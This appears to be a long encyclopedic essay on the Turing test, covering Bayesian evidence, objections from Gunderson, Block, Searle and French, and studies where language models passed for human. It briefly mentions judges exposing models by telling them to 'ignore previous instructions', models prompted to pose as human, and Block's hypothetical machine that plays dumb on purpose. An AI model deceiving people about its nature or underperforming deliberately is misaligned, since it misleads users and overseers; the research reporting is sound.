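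Open questioning can test a wide range of abilities quickly because the interrogator can change the subject by typing a line, and the machine's builders don't know which subject he will choose next. If a machine can handle nine subjects out of ten, and the interrogator picks a new subject at random for each question, the machine has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 questions without meeting a subject it can't handle, but only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. Fifty questions might take an afternoon, whereas testing every ability separately could take years. The calculation assumes that the interrogator ranges over all subjects, and one who sticks to hobbies and holidays will learn far less.

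Gunderson objected in 1964 that the imitation game is only one task. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a good player must have a memory, do some arithmetic, and know the rules of games and a little about politics. It says it is inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and bad at everything else. This reply seems right about the many things people do with words, but it is less convincing about Descartes's second test, the test of actions, since a person can talk very well about riding a bicycle without being able to ride one.

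Dennett also denied that any of this reduces thinking to behaviour. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he calls Turing's approach "just scientific", because whatever thinking is, it should have effects that we can observe. He compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which replaces a delicate judgement about whether the ball went in with an indisputable result. The comparison holds only partly, because no rule sets what fooling an interrogator counts for, as the rules of basketball do for a basket. This may be why the test didn't settle the debate, as Dennett thinks Turing intended it to. In his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test*, he describes it as a would-be "conversation-stopper" that started half a century of argument.

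### Putting the evidence as a ratio

The strength of the evidence depends on how often thinking machines would pass and on how often unthinking ones would. Statisticians combine the two in a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of passing if the machine thinks) ÷ (probability of passing if it does not)

In this section, a machine "thinks" if it understands what it says. The strength of a passed Turing test as evidence of thinking depends on how likely a thinking machine is to pass, divided by how likely an unthinking machine is to pass. Multiplying the odds that the machine thinks, as they stood before the test, by this ratio gives the odds after it passes. If the ratio is 1, both kinds of machine pass equally often, so passing is not evidence either way. The higher the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence that the machine thinks.

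Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine that understands would pass the test 60% of the time and one that doesn't would pass 3% of the time. The machine that understands would sometimes fail, perhaps because it thinks too differently from people or refuses to lie, but it would still be 20 times as likely to pass. If we gave a machine a 10% chance of understanding before the test, the odds were 1 to 9. After it passes, they are 20 to 9, which is a chance of about 69%.

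The table gives the chance that the machine understands if it has passed, for this ratio and two others. The ratio would be 1.2 if machines without understanding passed half the time, and 200 if they passed 0.3% of the time.

| Chance before the test | After passing, ratio 1.2 | After passing, ratio 20 | After passing, ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 12% | 69% | 96% |
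| 50% | 55% | 95% | 99.5% |

With the same numbers, failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. A machine that understands fails 40% of the time, and a machine without understanding fails 97% of the time, so a failure lowers a 10% chance that the machine understands only to about 4%.

The ratio also makes sense of a conflict that *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2008) tries to resolve. Philosophers mostly agree that the test is "hopelessly flawed" as a sufficient condition for intelligence. Yet if a machine really passed a full test, Shieber thinks that only our "orneriness" could make us deny that it was intelligent. Philosophers have imagined machines that pass without understanding, such as one that looks up every reply in a vast table, or a room in which a man follows rules for arranging Chinese symbols he can't read. If such machines are possible, the ratio's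 bottom number isn't zero, but it could still be extremely small, so both attitudes can be right.

The argument therefore depends on the bottom number, the chance that a machine that doesn't understand will pass. Such a machine could pass by luck or by some method. Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might get through a single session by chance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that enough long sessions, with different and expert players, can make this as unlikely as one wishes. With the invented numbers, a machine that relied on luck would pass two independent tests only 0.09% of the time. But repetition doesn't help against a method that works on every interrogator, because a machine that has one will pass the second test as easily as the first. Engineers could also copy the method. As Abramson points out in discussing Descartes, once a single unthinking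 machine can converse, a factory can make any number of them, and soon most of the machines that pass might be of that kind.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure how often machines without understanding pass the test. We would have to collect machines that we already knew understood nothing and count how many passed. This is easy with pocket calculators, which never pass, but people disagree about whether a machine that converses well belongs in the collection. The rate may also depend on how engineers build the machines, since a program that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may be able to sound human without understanding.

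### Bodies and origins

A critic can reject the comparison between machines and other people on the grounds that other people have bodies and origins like ours. Each of us knows from our own experience that at least one human being thinks. When someone with the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing says the same kinds of things, it is reasonable to suppose that their words have the same kind of cause. A machine has neither that brain nor that upbringing, so the critic can argue that the same words from a machine aren't good evidence of thought. Similarly, smoke above a chimney is good evidence of a fire, but smoke on a theatre stage isn't, because theatres have machines that make it.

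This is a good objection to the argument as stated in the numbered premises. Before a human stranger speaks, we are almost certain that she thinks, but we start with a good deal of doubt about a machine. We can therefore give the same conversation equal weight in both cases and still end up much less sure about the machine. But the conversation still counts as evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 20, even someone who had put the chance that the machine thinks at 1% should raise it to 17%. A critic who wants to leave it at 1% needs to show that machines without understanding would pass easily, and the difference in bodies doesn't show that by itself.

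We also need to know which similarities matter. We share kidneys with other people as well as brains, and nobody thinks that kidneys are necessary for thought. Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of the role it plays in a creature's life, so creatures made of very different materials could have beliefs and pains. Functionalism is controversial, but an imaginary case makes it easier to believe. Suppose that a creature with no recognisable brain stepped out of a spacecraft, learned English and then discussed sonnets as skilfully as the witness in Turing's example. Few people would insist on examining its insides before crediting it with thought.

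One important difference between the visitor and a machine is that nobody made the visitor to convince us. Engineers who want a machine to pass will keep the designs that fool people, whether or not those designs understand anything. A teacher has a similar reason to be careful about a good mark when she knows the student practised on the same questions. Selecting designs this way seems a better ground for suspicion than the machine's lack of flesh and blood.

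The philosopher Paul Schweizer thought that we credit individual people with intelligence because we know what human beings have achieved, and that machines would need a comparable record of inventing languages and games and composing symphonies to be credited in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this explanation, since small children seem to treat their parents as thinking beings long before they know of such achievements.

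Robert French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the test would have to be intelligent, but he thought none ever would. Interrogators could ask whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal, or whether a pen makes a better weapon than a grand piano makes a wheelbarrow. People answer such questions from associations built up over a lifetime. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, adds that these questions can reveal even physical differences between the players, and that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as we have. If he is right, a machine that passed would have much more in common with us than the way it talks.

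The encyclopedia entry is sceptical of French's argument. French thought that "Flugly" would be a good name for a teddy bear, but at least one of the entry's authors thinks it would be a terrible one, so human answers may not be as uniform as his argument requires. The entry also says there is no reason why a machine that learns couldn't acquire the same associations as a child does. If it could acquire them from what people have written about their lives, passing the test would reveal little about whether the machine had lived anything like a human life.

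The difference in bodies hardly matters if "thinking" means problem-solving, because a machine that finds checkmate has solved the problem whatever it is made of. It matters most if "thinking" means consciousness, since the only beings we are confident are conscious have living nervous systems. The rules of the imitation game also weaken the evidence about consciousness. When a friend types that she has toothache, we believe her partly because she has no reason to lie. But a machine asked whether it has ever been in pain has to say yes to pass for human. Machines with and without feelings would give that answer about equally often, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

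## Passing without thinking, and thinking without passing

How much a passed Turing test proves depends on whether something that doesn't think could also pass. Because such cases are hard to count, philosophers have looked for examples by imagining machines, including some that nobody could build. They have also imagined a being that thinks but fails the test.

### Gunderson's box of rocks

Keith Gunderson parodied Turing's game in *The Imitation Game* (1964). In his version, a man and a woman stand behind a wall with a small opening. The interrogator puts his foot through, one of them steps on his toe, and he has to tell which one it was from the way they did it. Gunderson then replaces the man with a box of rocks, fitted with an electric eye that detects the foot and releases a rock onto the toe. The interrogator may well guess wrong as often as he did when the man played, but we wouldn't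 conclude that rocks can imitate people.

As an argument against Turing, the parody runs as follows.

1. If doing as well as a person in the imitation game shows that a machine thinks, then doing as well as a person in the toe-stepping game shows that a box of rocks can imitate.
2. A box of rocks could do as well as a person in the toe-stepping game.
3. A box of rocks can't imitate anything.

So doing as well as a person in the imitation game doesn't show that a machine thinks.

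Gunderson's underlying point is that two things can get the same result in different ways, and that the way sometimes matters. He mentions John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. The drill outlasted him, which showed that digging tunnels doesn't require muscles, not that the drill had them.

The best reply is to deny premise 1, because the toe-stepping game tests much less than Turing's. In the toe-stepping game, the interrogator can only put out his foot, and one simple mechanism can handle that. If he could call through the wall, "Twice this time, and gently", the box would drop its rock as before and lose. In Turing's game, he can ask for anything he can put into words. Gunderson has refuted the general rule that a machine shares a person's abilities whenever it can replace him in a game without anyone noticing, but Turing doesn't need that rule. To refute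 the narrower claim about conversation, Gunderson would need a mechanism as simple as the rock box that could hold a conversation.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block improved the view that passing the Turing test makes something intelligent before attacking it. He removed the human judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by an unintelligent one. He also allowed for beings that could respond sensibly but don't, such as someone who is paralysed. In the revised view, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types.

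Block then described a machine with only this capacity. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposed that programmers go through them all and store in the machine every conversation in which one party's remarks are always sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

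Suppose the interrogator types, "Do you like gardening?" The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, "Only when someone else does the digging." The interrogator asks, "Who does yours?" The machine now finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, "My nephew, when he wants something." The machine never works out anything about gardens or nephews, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

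His argument has three premises.

1. A machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour would pass any Turing test of up to an hour.
2. Such a machine is possible.
3. It would not be intelligent.

So passing the test doesn't guarantee intelligence.

The idea is older than Block's paper. Shieber traces it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who remarked in 1956 that a machine with a big enough dictionary of replies would pass Turing's test without thinking in the usual sense.

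One objection to premise 1 is that a longer test would catch the machine when its stored conversations ran out. Block answers that a test of unlimited length would exclude people too, since nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred years. For any length the examiners fix in advance, the programmers could in principle prepare a long enough list.

One possible objection to premise 3 is that we have always judged intelligence by what people say and do, so Block is changing the meaning of the word by looking inside the machine. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. We would think Jones a genius until we found out how he did it, and then we would change our minds about him without changing what we meant by "genius". Shieber points out that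 the same trick works in conversation, and gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so that both judges have an intelligent conversation to which the program contributes nothing.

Block accepts that a machine could have intelligence of its own. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he would count the resulting intelligence as the machine's, just as ours is our own although our parents did a great deal to produce it. But when the machine he describes makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply in that same conversation. A footnote adds that the machine would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers, because what it does with the stored sentences is so simple.

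Pruss (2024) also gives an argument that does not depend on programmers. He supposes that for every possible conversation there is a fact about what a particular woman, Alice, would say next. A machine holding all those answers is then possible, even if nobody knows them. The supposition is doubtful if Alice's replies depend partly on chance, but the machine would only need answers she might plausibly give.

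McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects more surprisingly to premise 3 that the table might be intelligent after all. Suppose scientists wrote a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, and we were willing to call it intelligent. In one hour it can pass through only a finite number of states. Programmers often speed up a program by storing results instead of recalculating them. If they kept doing this to the model of Aunt Bertha, they would eventually have a table of every reply she could give in an hour. The replies stay the same, so McDermott concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program.

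McDermott's argument makes premise 3 less obvious, but rewriting a program can still remove the thinking even if it preserves every reply. A calculator can print a multiplication table that gives the same answers, but the printed table doesn't multiply. To fill in Aunt Bertha's table, the programmers would have to work out every reply beforehand, perhaps by running the original program through every conversation. Any thinking seems to have happened then, and the machine that later looks up the results need not repeat it.

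### The size of the table

Premise 2 depends on what "possible" means, because the table would be enormous. Two people can speak 100 words in about half a minute. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, strings of that length. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole string, the table would need the atoms of 10^220 universes.

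Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so a fairer estimate allows for the patterns of English. A reader partway through an English sentence can often guess the next letter, and Shieber uses the estimate that each further character adds only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. At that rate, 500 characters, or roughly 100 words, give 2^500 likely strings, or about 3 × 10^150. That is still more than 10^70 times the number of atoms.

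Block describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might type, so only the interrogator's half of the conversation makes the tree branch. If he types 250 of the 500 characters, there are about 2^250, or 2 × 10^75, possible versions of his half, which is fewer than the number of atoms. But this only doubles the length of conversation that the machine can handle. Once the interrogator has typed 500 characters himself, perhaps after a few minutes, there are again 3 × 10^150 possible versions.

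An hour-long test requires far more. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings, based on 100 sentences of 20 words and an admittedly arbitrary guess at how many such sentences make sense. McDermott lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words, and calculates about 10^367 possibilities for one turn. He gives a total of about 10^17,500 for 50 turns. His figures multiply out to about 10^18,350, but a table of either size would be too big to fit in the universe.

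Block accepts that nobody could build his machine but says this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every case we can coherently imagine. Defining a bird as an animal that flies would be a mistake even if bats had never existed. Still, he speculates that the machine might fit inside a human head in a region where matter could be divided without limit. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

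Block also suggests a smaller machine that would combine some stored conversations with tricks, such as turning the interrogator's statements into questions. It wouldn't have to reply perfectly, because people misread sentences, get bored and talk without listening. McDermott objects that nobody has shown how a few tricks could greatly reduce the number of stored conversations without solving the hard problems of how language works. This is a reasonable objection to Block's sketch, since he never specifies the tricks or how much they would save.

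### What Shieber's reply rescues

Block treats the size of his machine as irrelevant, but Shieber builds an argument on it.

1. A machine that works only from stored conversations needs about twice as much storage for every further character the interrogator may type.
2. The universe can hold only a limited amount of information.
3. So beyond a certain length of conversation, no such machine could have a reply ready for everything.
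4. An interrogator who holds enough conversations of more than that length will almost certainly reach one that the machine can't handle.

So a machine that keeps passing such tests isn't working only from stored conversations.

Shieber assumes that the universe could hold 10^200 bits, which he thinks is far too generous, and finds that the critical length for a complete table would be about 670 characters, or 140 words. People speak that many words in under a minute. Even with 10^1200 bits, the table would run out at about 800 words, which is less than five minutes of talk.

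Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the calculation. A store the size of the universe would support a test of about 37 seconds, but because no signal travels faster than light, fetching replies from it would take billions of years. Allowing for this delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a ball one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words. Storing a thousand times as much information in the ball would add only about two words.

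Premise 4 includes the words "almost certainly" because an interrogator can try only a tiny sample of the possible conversations and might happen to choose ones that the machine has stored. Shieber calculates how unlikely this is for a machine that can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If the interrogator picks 100 at random, the machine has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of responding sensibly in three-quarters of them. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 1 in 10^27.

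Real interrogators don't choose what to say at random. Shieber expects them to do better than random choice, since they can follow up anything suspicious. But many would start with the weather and their journey, so a machine that stored only the most likely conversations could do much better against them than calculated.

Shieber agrees with Block that a machine could in principle pass the test without being intelligent. His reply therefore can't rescue the test as a definition of intelligence, and he doesn't say it does. He argues that passing is enough for intelligence in the actual world, where nobody can build Block's machine. This resembles Copeland's view that Turing needed the test to work only for machines that could exist.

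That claim survives Block's machine, but Shieber acknowledges that another argument might still defeat it. A program could store some patterns and calculate the rest, without storing whole conversations or understanding them. Physics sets no obvious limit on how well such a program could talk. Ruling out the table therefore makes a pass better evidence of thinking, but a pass still doesn't guarantee that the machine thinks.

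### The Chinese room

Shieber describes two ways of thinking about intelligence. Some people think of it as like a cold. A boy can cough and complain to get out of school without having a cold, because having one also requires a germ. Other people think of it as like fluency in Italian. If a man has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent. The philosopher John Searle thought understanding was more like the cold.

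In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside push in slips of Chinese writing. He recognises the characters only by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to push back out. He doesn't know that the slips coming in are questions and the ones he sends out are answers. Nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

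Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written. These programs answered questions about simple stories, including things the story left unsaid. If a man in a story gets a burnt hamburger at a restaurant and storms out without paying, a program might answer that he didn't eat it. Some people said such a program literally understood the story. Searle called the general view behind this claim "strong AI", the view that a computer has a mind simply because it runs the right program.

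Searle later set out his argument in roughly these steps.

1. A computer program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form, or shape.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols by their form is never enough by itself for a grasp of what they mean.

So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

The Chinese room supports premise 3. In the thought experiment, Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, but he understands no Chinese. He still held that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He claimed that brains think because of their physical and chemical powers, and that a computer wouldn't acquire those powers by running a program.

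Searle's room is harder to dismiss than Block's machine because its rule book can be as sophisticated as you like. Instead of listing whole conversations, it could contain methods for parsing sentences, drawing inferences and keeping track of the topic, so Shieber's calculation about storage doesn't apply. Searle published the argument together with the most common replies and his answers to them.

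The systems reply holds that Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the baskets and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Nobody expects a single part of a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

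This answer is weaker than it looks, because Searle assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does either. Suppose you ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, and he says no. If you ask in Chinese, his memorised rules might produce the answer yes. The two sets of answers would express different beliefs and memories, and it isn't obvious that the English ones settle whether anything in him understands Chinese. Searle found the idea of a second mind implausible. He also argued that if taking in information and producing an output were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands. But defenders of the reply don't have to credit every such process with understanding. They can exclude the stomach because it can't hold a conversation.

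The picture of a man with a book also makes the system seem simpler than it would be. If the program needed a trillion steps per reply and Searle took one second per step, a single answer would take more than 30,000 years. This doesn't refute him, since speed may not determine whether a system understands. But it does mean we have little idea what such a system would be like, so it would be unwise to rely on our first impression that nothing in it understands.

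Critics who make the robot reply grant that a computer in a room might not understand, so they put it in a robot with a camera and arms. The robot can see hamburgers and pick them up, so its symbol for "hamburger" is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that these critics had already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined his room inside the robot. Unknown to him, some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera and some he sends out move the arms, but he is still only following rules about their shapes.

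The second half of Searle's answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since the robot could know where the characters come from even if Searle doesn't. The first half is a real difficulty for the Turing test. If the robot understands only because of its camera and arms, then the same program without them might give the same typed answers and understand nothing, and a typed conversation wouldn't reveal the difference.

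In the brain-simulator reply, the program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a question and answers it, instead of applying rules about stories or restaurants. It would be hard to say that the program doesn't understand without also saying that she doesn't. Searle answered by replacing the rule book with a set of water pipes. He opens and shuts valves according to instructions, and each valve corresponds to a connection between nerve cells. The right answer comes out at the end, but he doesn't understand Chinese, and he thought it absurd to say that the pipes do. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

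Whether Searle is right depends on what understanding is like. A computer simulating a storm produces no rain, but a computer simulating an accountant adding up a bill does add up the bill. A perfect simulation of a mind would lack understanding if understanding is like rain, but would have it if understanding is like addition. Searle's pipes don't settle this, because although they look nothing like a mind, neither would a brain if you could see only individual cells exchanging chemicals.

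Block imagined a similar case, in which a robot's head contains a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing how your mind works. Someone asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is. The tiny person uses the manual to work out what noise you would make and has the robot say "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer. Block thought that this robot arguably had no thoughts. But he didn't accept Searle's general conclusion, and held that some systems of this kind would be intelligent if their inner states caused one another as ours do. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his remarks about robots of this kind had gone too far.

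Shieber dismisses Searle's argument as resting on an article of faith "too woolly to argue against". That is too harsh, because the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and it is reasonable to ask what else could. But premise 3 covers every possible program, and the example supports it only if we already assume that the larger system understands nothing. The systems reply is the best of the three because it denies this assumption, and Searle never showed that it was wrong.

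### French's questions and the seagull

Robert French accepted that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but objected that some intelligent machines would fail it. His paper *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) concentrates on what he called the subcognitive level, the mental processes below our awareness. For example, in experiments where people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word, they recognise "butter" more quickly just after seeing "bread" than after seeing an unrelated word. The difference is a fraction of a second, and people don't produce it deliberately.

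French's interrogator would run such experiments on a group of people before the test and then give the same word pairs to both hidden players. The player whose response times matched the group's would probably be the human. The organisers could prevent this by hiding how long each answer took, but the interrogator could still ask the players to rate invented names or unusual uses for objects. French doubted that anyone could ban all such questions, because our unconscious associations affect how we understand comparisons, jokes and much else in ordinary conversation.

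His argument can be put like this.

1. An interrogator can ask questions whose answers depend on a great many unconscious associations.
2. People acquire these associations by living with human bodies in a human culture.
3. A machine that hasn't lived in this way will lack many of them, so a skilled interrogator will catch it.
4. Something could think without having lived in this way.

So a machine could think and still fail the Turing test.

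French compared the test to one for flight. He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject "moving through the air", since a thrown pebble does that, and "staying up for a long time", since clouds do that. They give up and agree on a "Seagull Test" instead. They will watch two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other a machine, and accept that the machine flies if they can't tell which is which.

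Anything that passes the Seagull Test flies. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats also fly, but they fail the test because none of them moves quite like a seagull. An engineer trying to pass it would have to spend years imitating the way gulls bank and flap, and might never invent the aeroplane. French thought the Turing test had the same fault, because it can detect the kind of intelligence that human life produces but would reject any other kind.

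Block similarly warns against what he calls human chauvinism. In his example, we trade with Martians, read their articles and enjoy their films, and then psychologists find that their minds work quite differently from ours. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the Martians were never intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that with good enough translators any two intelligent beings should be able to hold some sort of conversation. Even if so, conversing with people is much easier than passing for one of them. A Martian with an excellent interpreter could discuss astronomy with us but still be identified as a Martian when asked about its schooldays.

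A thinking being could also fail the test for reasons unrelated to its associations. Block mentions a machine that believes acting intelligently is against its interests, and so might play dumb throughout even though it could have answered every question.

The best reply to French is that his conclusion is correct but doesn't count against Turing, who never said that a thinking machine had to pass the test. The encyclopedia calls the charge of chauvinism "completely beside the point". Similarly, failing people who speak excellent Portuguese doesn't make a Spanish exam bad, unless the examiners claim that anyone who fails it can't speak any language.

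Premise 3 would also fail if machines could pick up human associations from human writing, but that would do nothing for the Martian.

### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

If the Turing test defines thinking, every machine that passes must think and every machine that fails must not. If passing is only a sufficient condition, a machine that fails may still think, but every machine that passes must think. This requirement can cover every imaginable machine or, less strictly, only machines that could exist. A pass can be evidence of thinking even if the test is sometimes wrong.

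| Objection | Definition | Sufficient for any imaginable machine | Sufficient for machines that could exist | A pass as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunderson's box of rocks | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Block's machine | Defeated | Defeated | Survives, if Shieber is right | Survives |
| Searle's Chinese room | Defeated, if Searle is right | Defeated, if Searle is right | Defeated, if Searle is right | Defeated for computers, if Searle is right |
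| French's questions | Defeated | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Gunderson was right that how something gets a result can matter, but his box of rocks can't pass a Turing test, so it isn't an example of passing without thinking.

Block describes a machine that passes the Turing test without thinking, and French describes one that would think but fail the test. Either example is enough to refute the definition of thinking as passing the test.

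The Chinese room is the only one of the four that threatens the test's value as evidence. If running a program can never be enough for understanding, then a computer that passes gives us no reason to think its program has made it understand, however long and difficult the test was. Shieber observes that no amount of evidence will change the minds of people who believe they have a proof that machines can't think. But few people should be that sure of premise 3, and anyone who thinks Searle is probably right but might be wrong should still treat passing a demanding test as some evidence.

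Searle's argument also concerns only understanding. If "thinking" means solving problems, the Chinese room is not an objection, because the people outside get correct answers to difficult questions whether or not the man inside understands them.

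## What happened when machines passed

For most of the Turing test's history, philosophers had to imagine machines that could pass it, because no real machine came close. Language models now pass some versions. How impressive this is depends on the version and on which of Turing's standards one applies.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the program ELIZA in 1966. It plays a psychotherapist by matching keywords, so a sentence about the user's mother may get the reply, "Tell me more about your family." Some users credited it with understanding anyway, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. In controlled tests since 2023, ELIZA has fooled between 17% and 23% of judges, below the 30% in Turing's forecast and far below chance.

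From 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored an annual contest, the Loebner Prize. Each year the most humanlike program won a small award. There were larger awards for programs that judges couldn't tell from people, but nobody ever won them. In the early years each conversation had to keep to a single topic, the sort of restriction that Dennett thought would spoil the test. In 2008 the best entry, Elbot, fooled 3 of 12 judges, one judge short of Turing's 30%.

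The chatbot Eugene Goostman reached that figure in 2014, when it fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. As *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) mentions, it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and for not knowing things. It met Turing's forecast fourteen years late, but it would have fooled about 15 judges if they had all been guessing. With only 30 judges, a program that fools one in five on average would do at least as well as Goostman about 6% of the time.

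Nobody knows whether any of these programs fooled people as often as the man does in Turing's original game, because the organisers never ran that game for comparison.

### Tests with one hidden player

Language models first did well in an easier version of the test, in which the judge talks to a single hidden player and says whether it is a person or a machine. According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million people played an online game of this kind, with two-minute chats. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of those against a language model, so the models passed for human 40% of the time. However, the chats were less than half as long as the questioning in Turing's forecast.

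The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a public online Turing test (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). With the best set of instructions, it passed for human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. In a later test with five-minute conversations (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024), they reported pass rates of 54% for GPT-4, 67% for people and 22% for ELIZA. The second title overstates the result. Judges' verdicts on GPT-4 were close to chance, but they called real people human more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

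A judge with one hidden player may also be inclined to answer "human". With two hidden players, the judge has to choose between them and can compare the machine's answers with a real person's, which makes the game harder for the machine. In earlier tests of this kind, judges caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, first released in 2025) reports the best-known pass. The study recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged typed messages with two witnesses, a human and a machine, at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five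 minutes chose which one seemed to be the human. Across the 1,023 rounds, a typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge sent each witness only about four.

The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the plain instructions, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it background, such as the rules and recent news. In the persona instructions, they added that it should play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, and GPT-4o with the plain instructions.

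The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine could also reach 50% if the judges simply guessed, but these judges usually identified ELIZA, so they could spot a poor imitation. They did no better than chance against either model with a persona. Even with the plain instructions, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast, though the students could usually identify them.

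Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, for example, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style, such as a typing error, or how the conversation flowed, and many reported only a gut feeling. Questions about human experiences worked badly, perhaps because people have written so much about experiences like being in love that a model can easily imitate them. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

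### What a rate above 50% means

The 73% rate means that judges who compared GPT-4.5 with a real person usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human. It doesn't mean that GPT-4.5 is more human than people are. GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the persona, and over that many games, random guessing would nearly always give a rate between 44% and 56%. Anyone who knew that the judges usually erred this way could have reversed their verdicts and been right 73% of the time.

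Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 did too well to be indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people played, one might have a more convincing manner and usually win, but we wouldn't conclude that the winner had failed to pass for human. This reply is fair, but it also means that the judges were measuring how well each player fitted their idea of a person chatting online. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, like the model, had been told to act like introverted 19-year-olds and use slang.

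### Longer games, Finnish and speech

Jones and Bergen later ran longer games, using GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. In 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 people from Prolific, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. A typical conversation now had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge. This is still a short examination, since a machine that could handle nine subjects in ten would get through 11 questions on random subjects about 31% of the time.

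Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish and expected the machine to fail. Language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In earlier, similar research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. But when 36 people played against OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, 17 picked the human in the end, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided.

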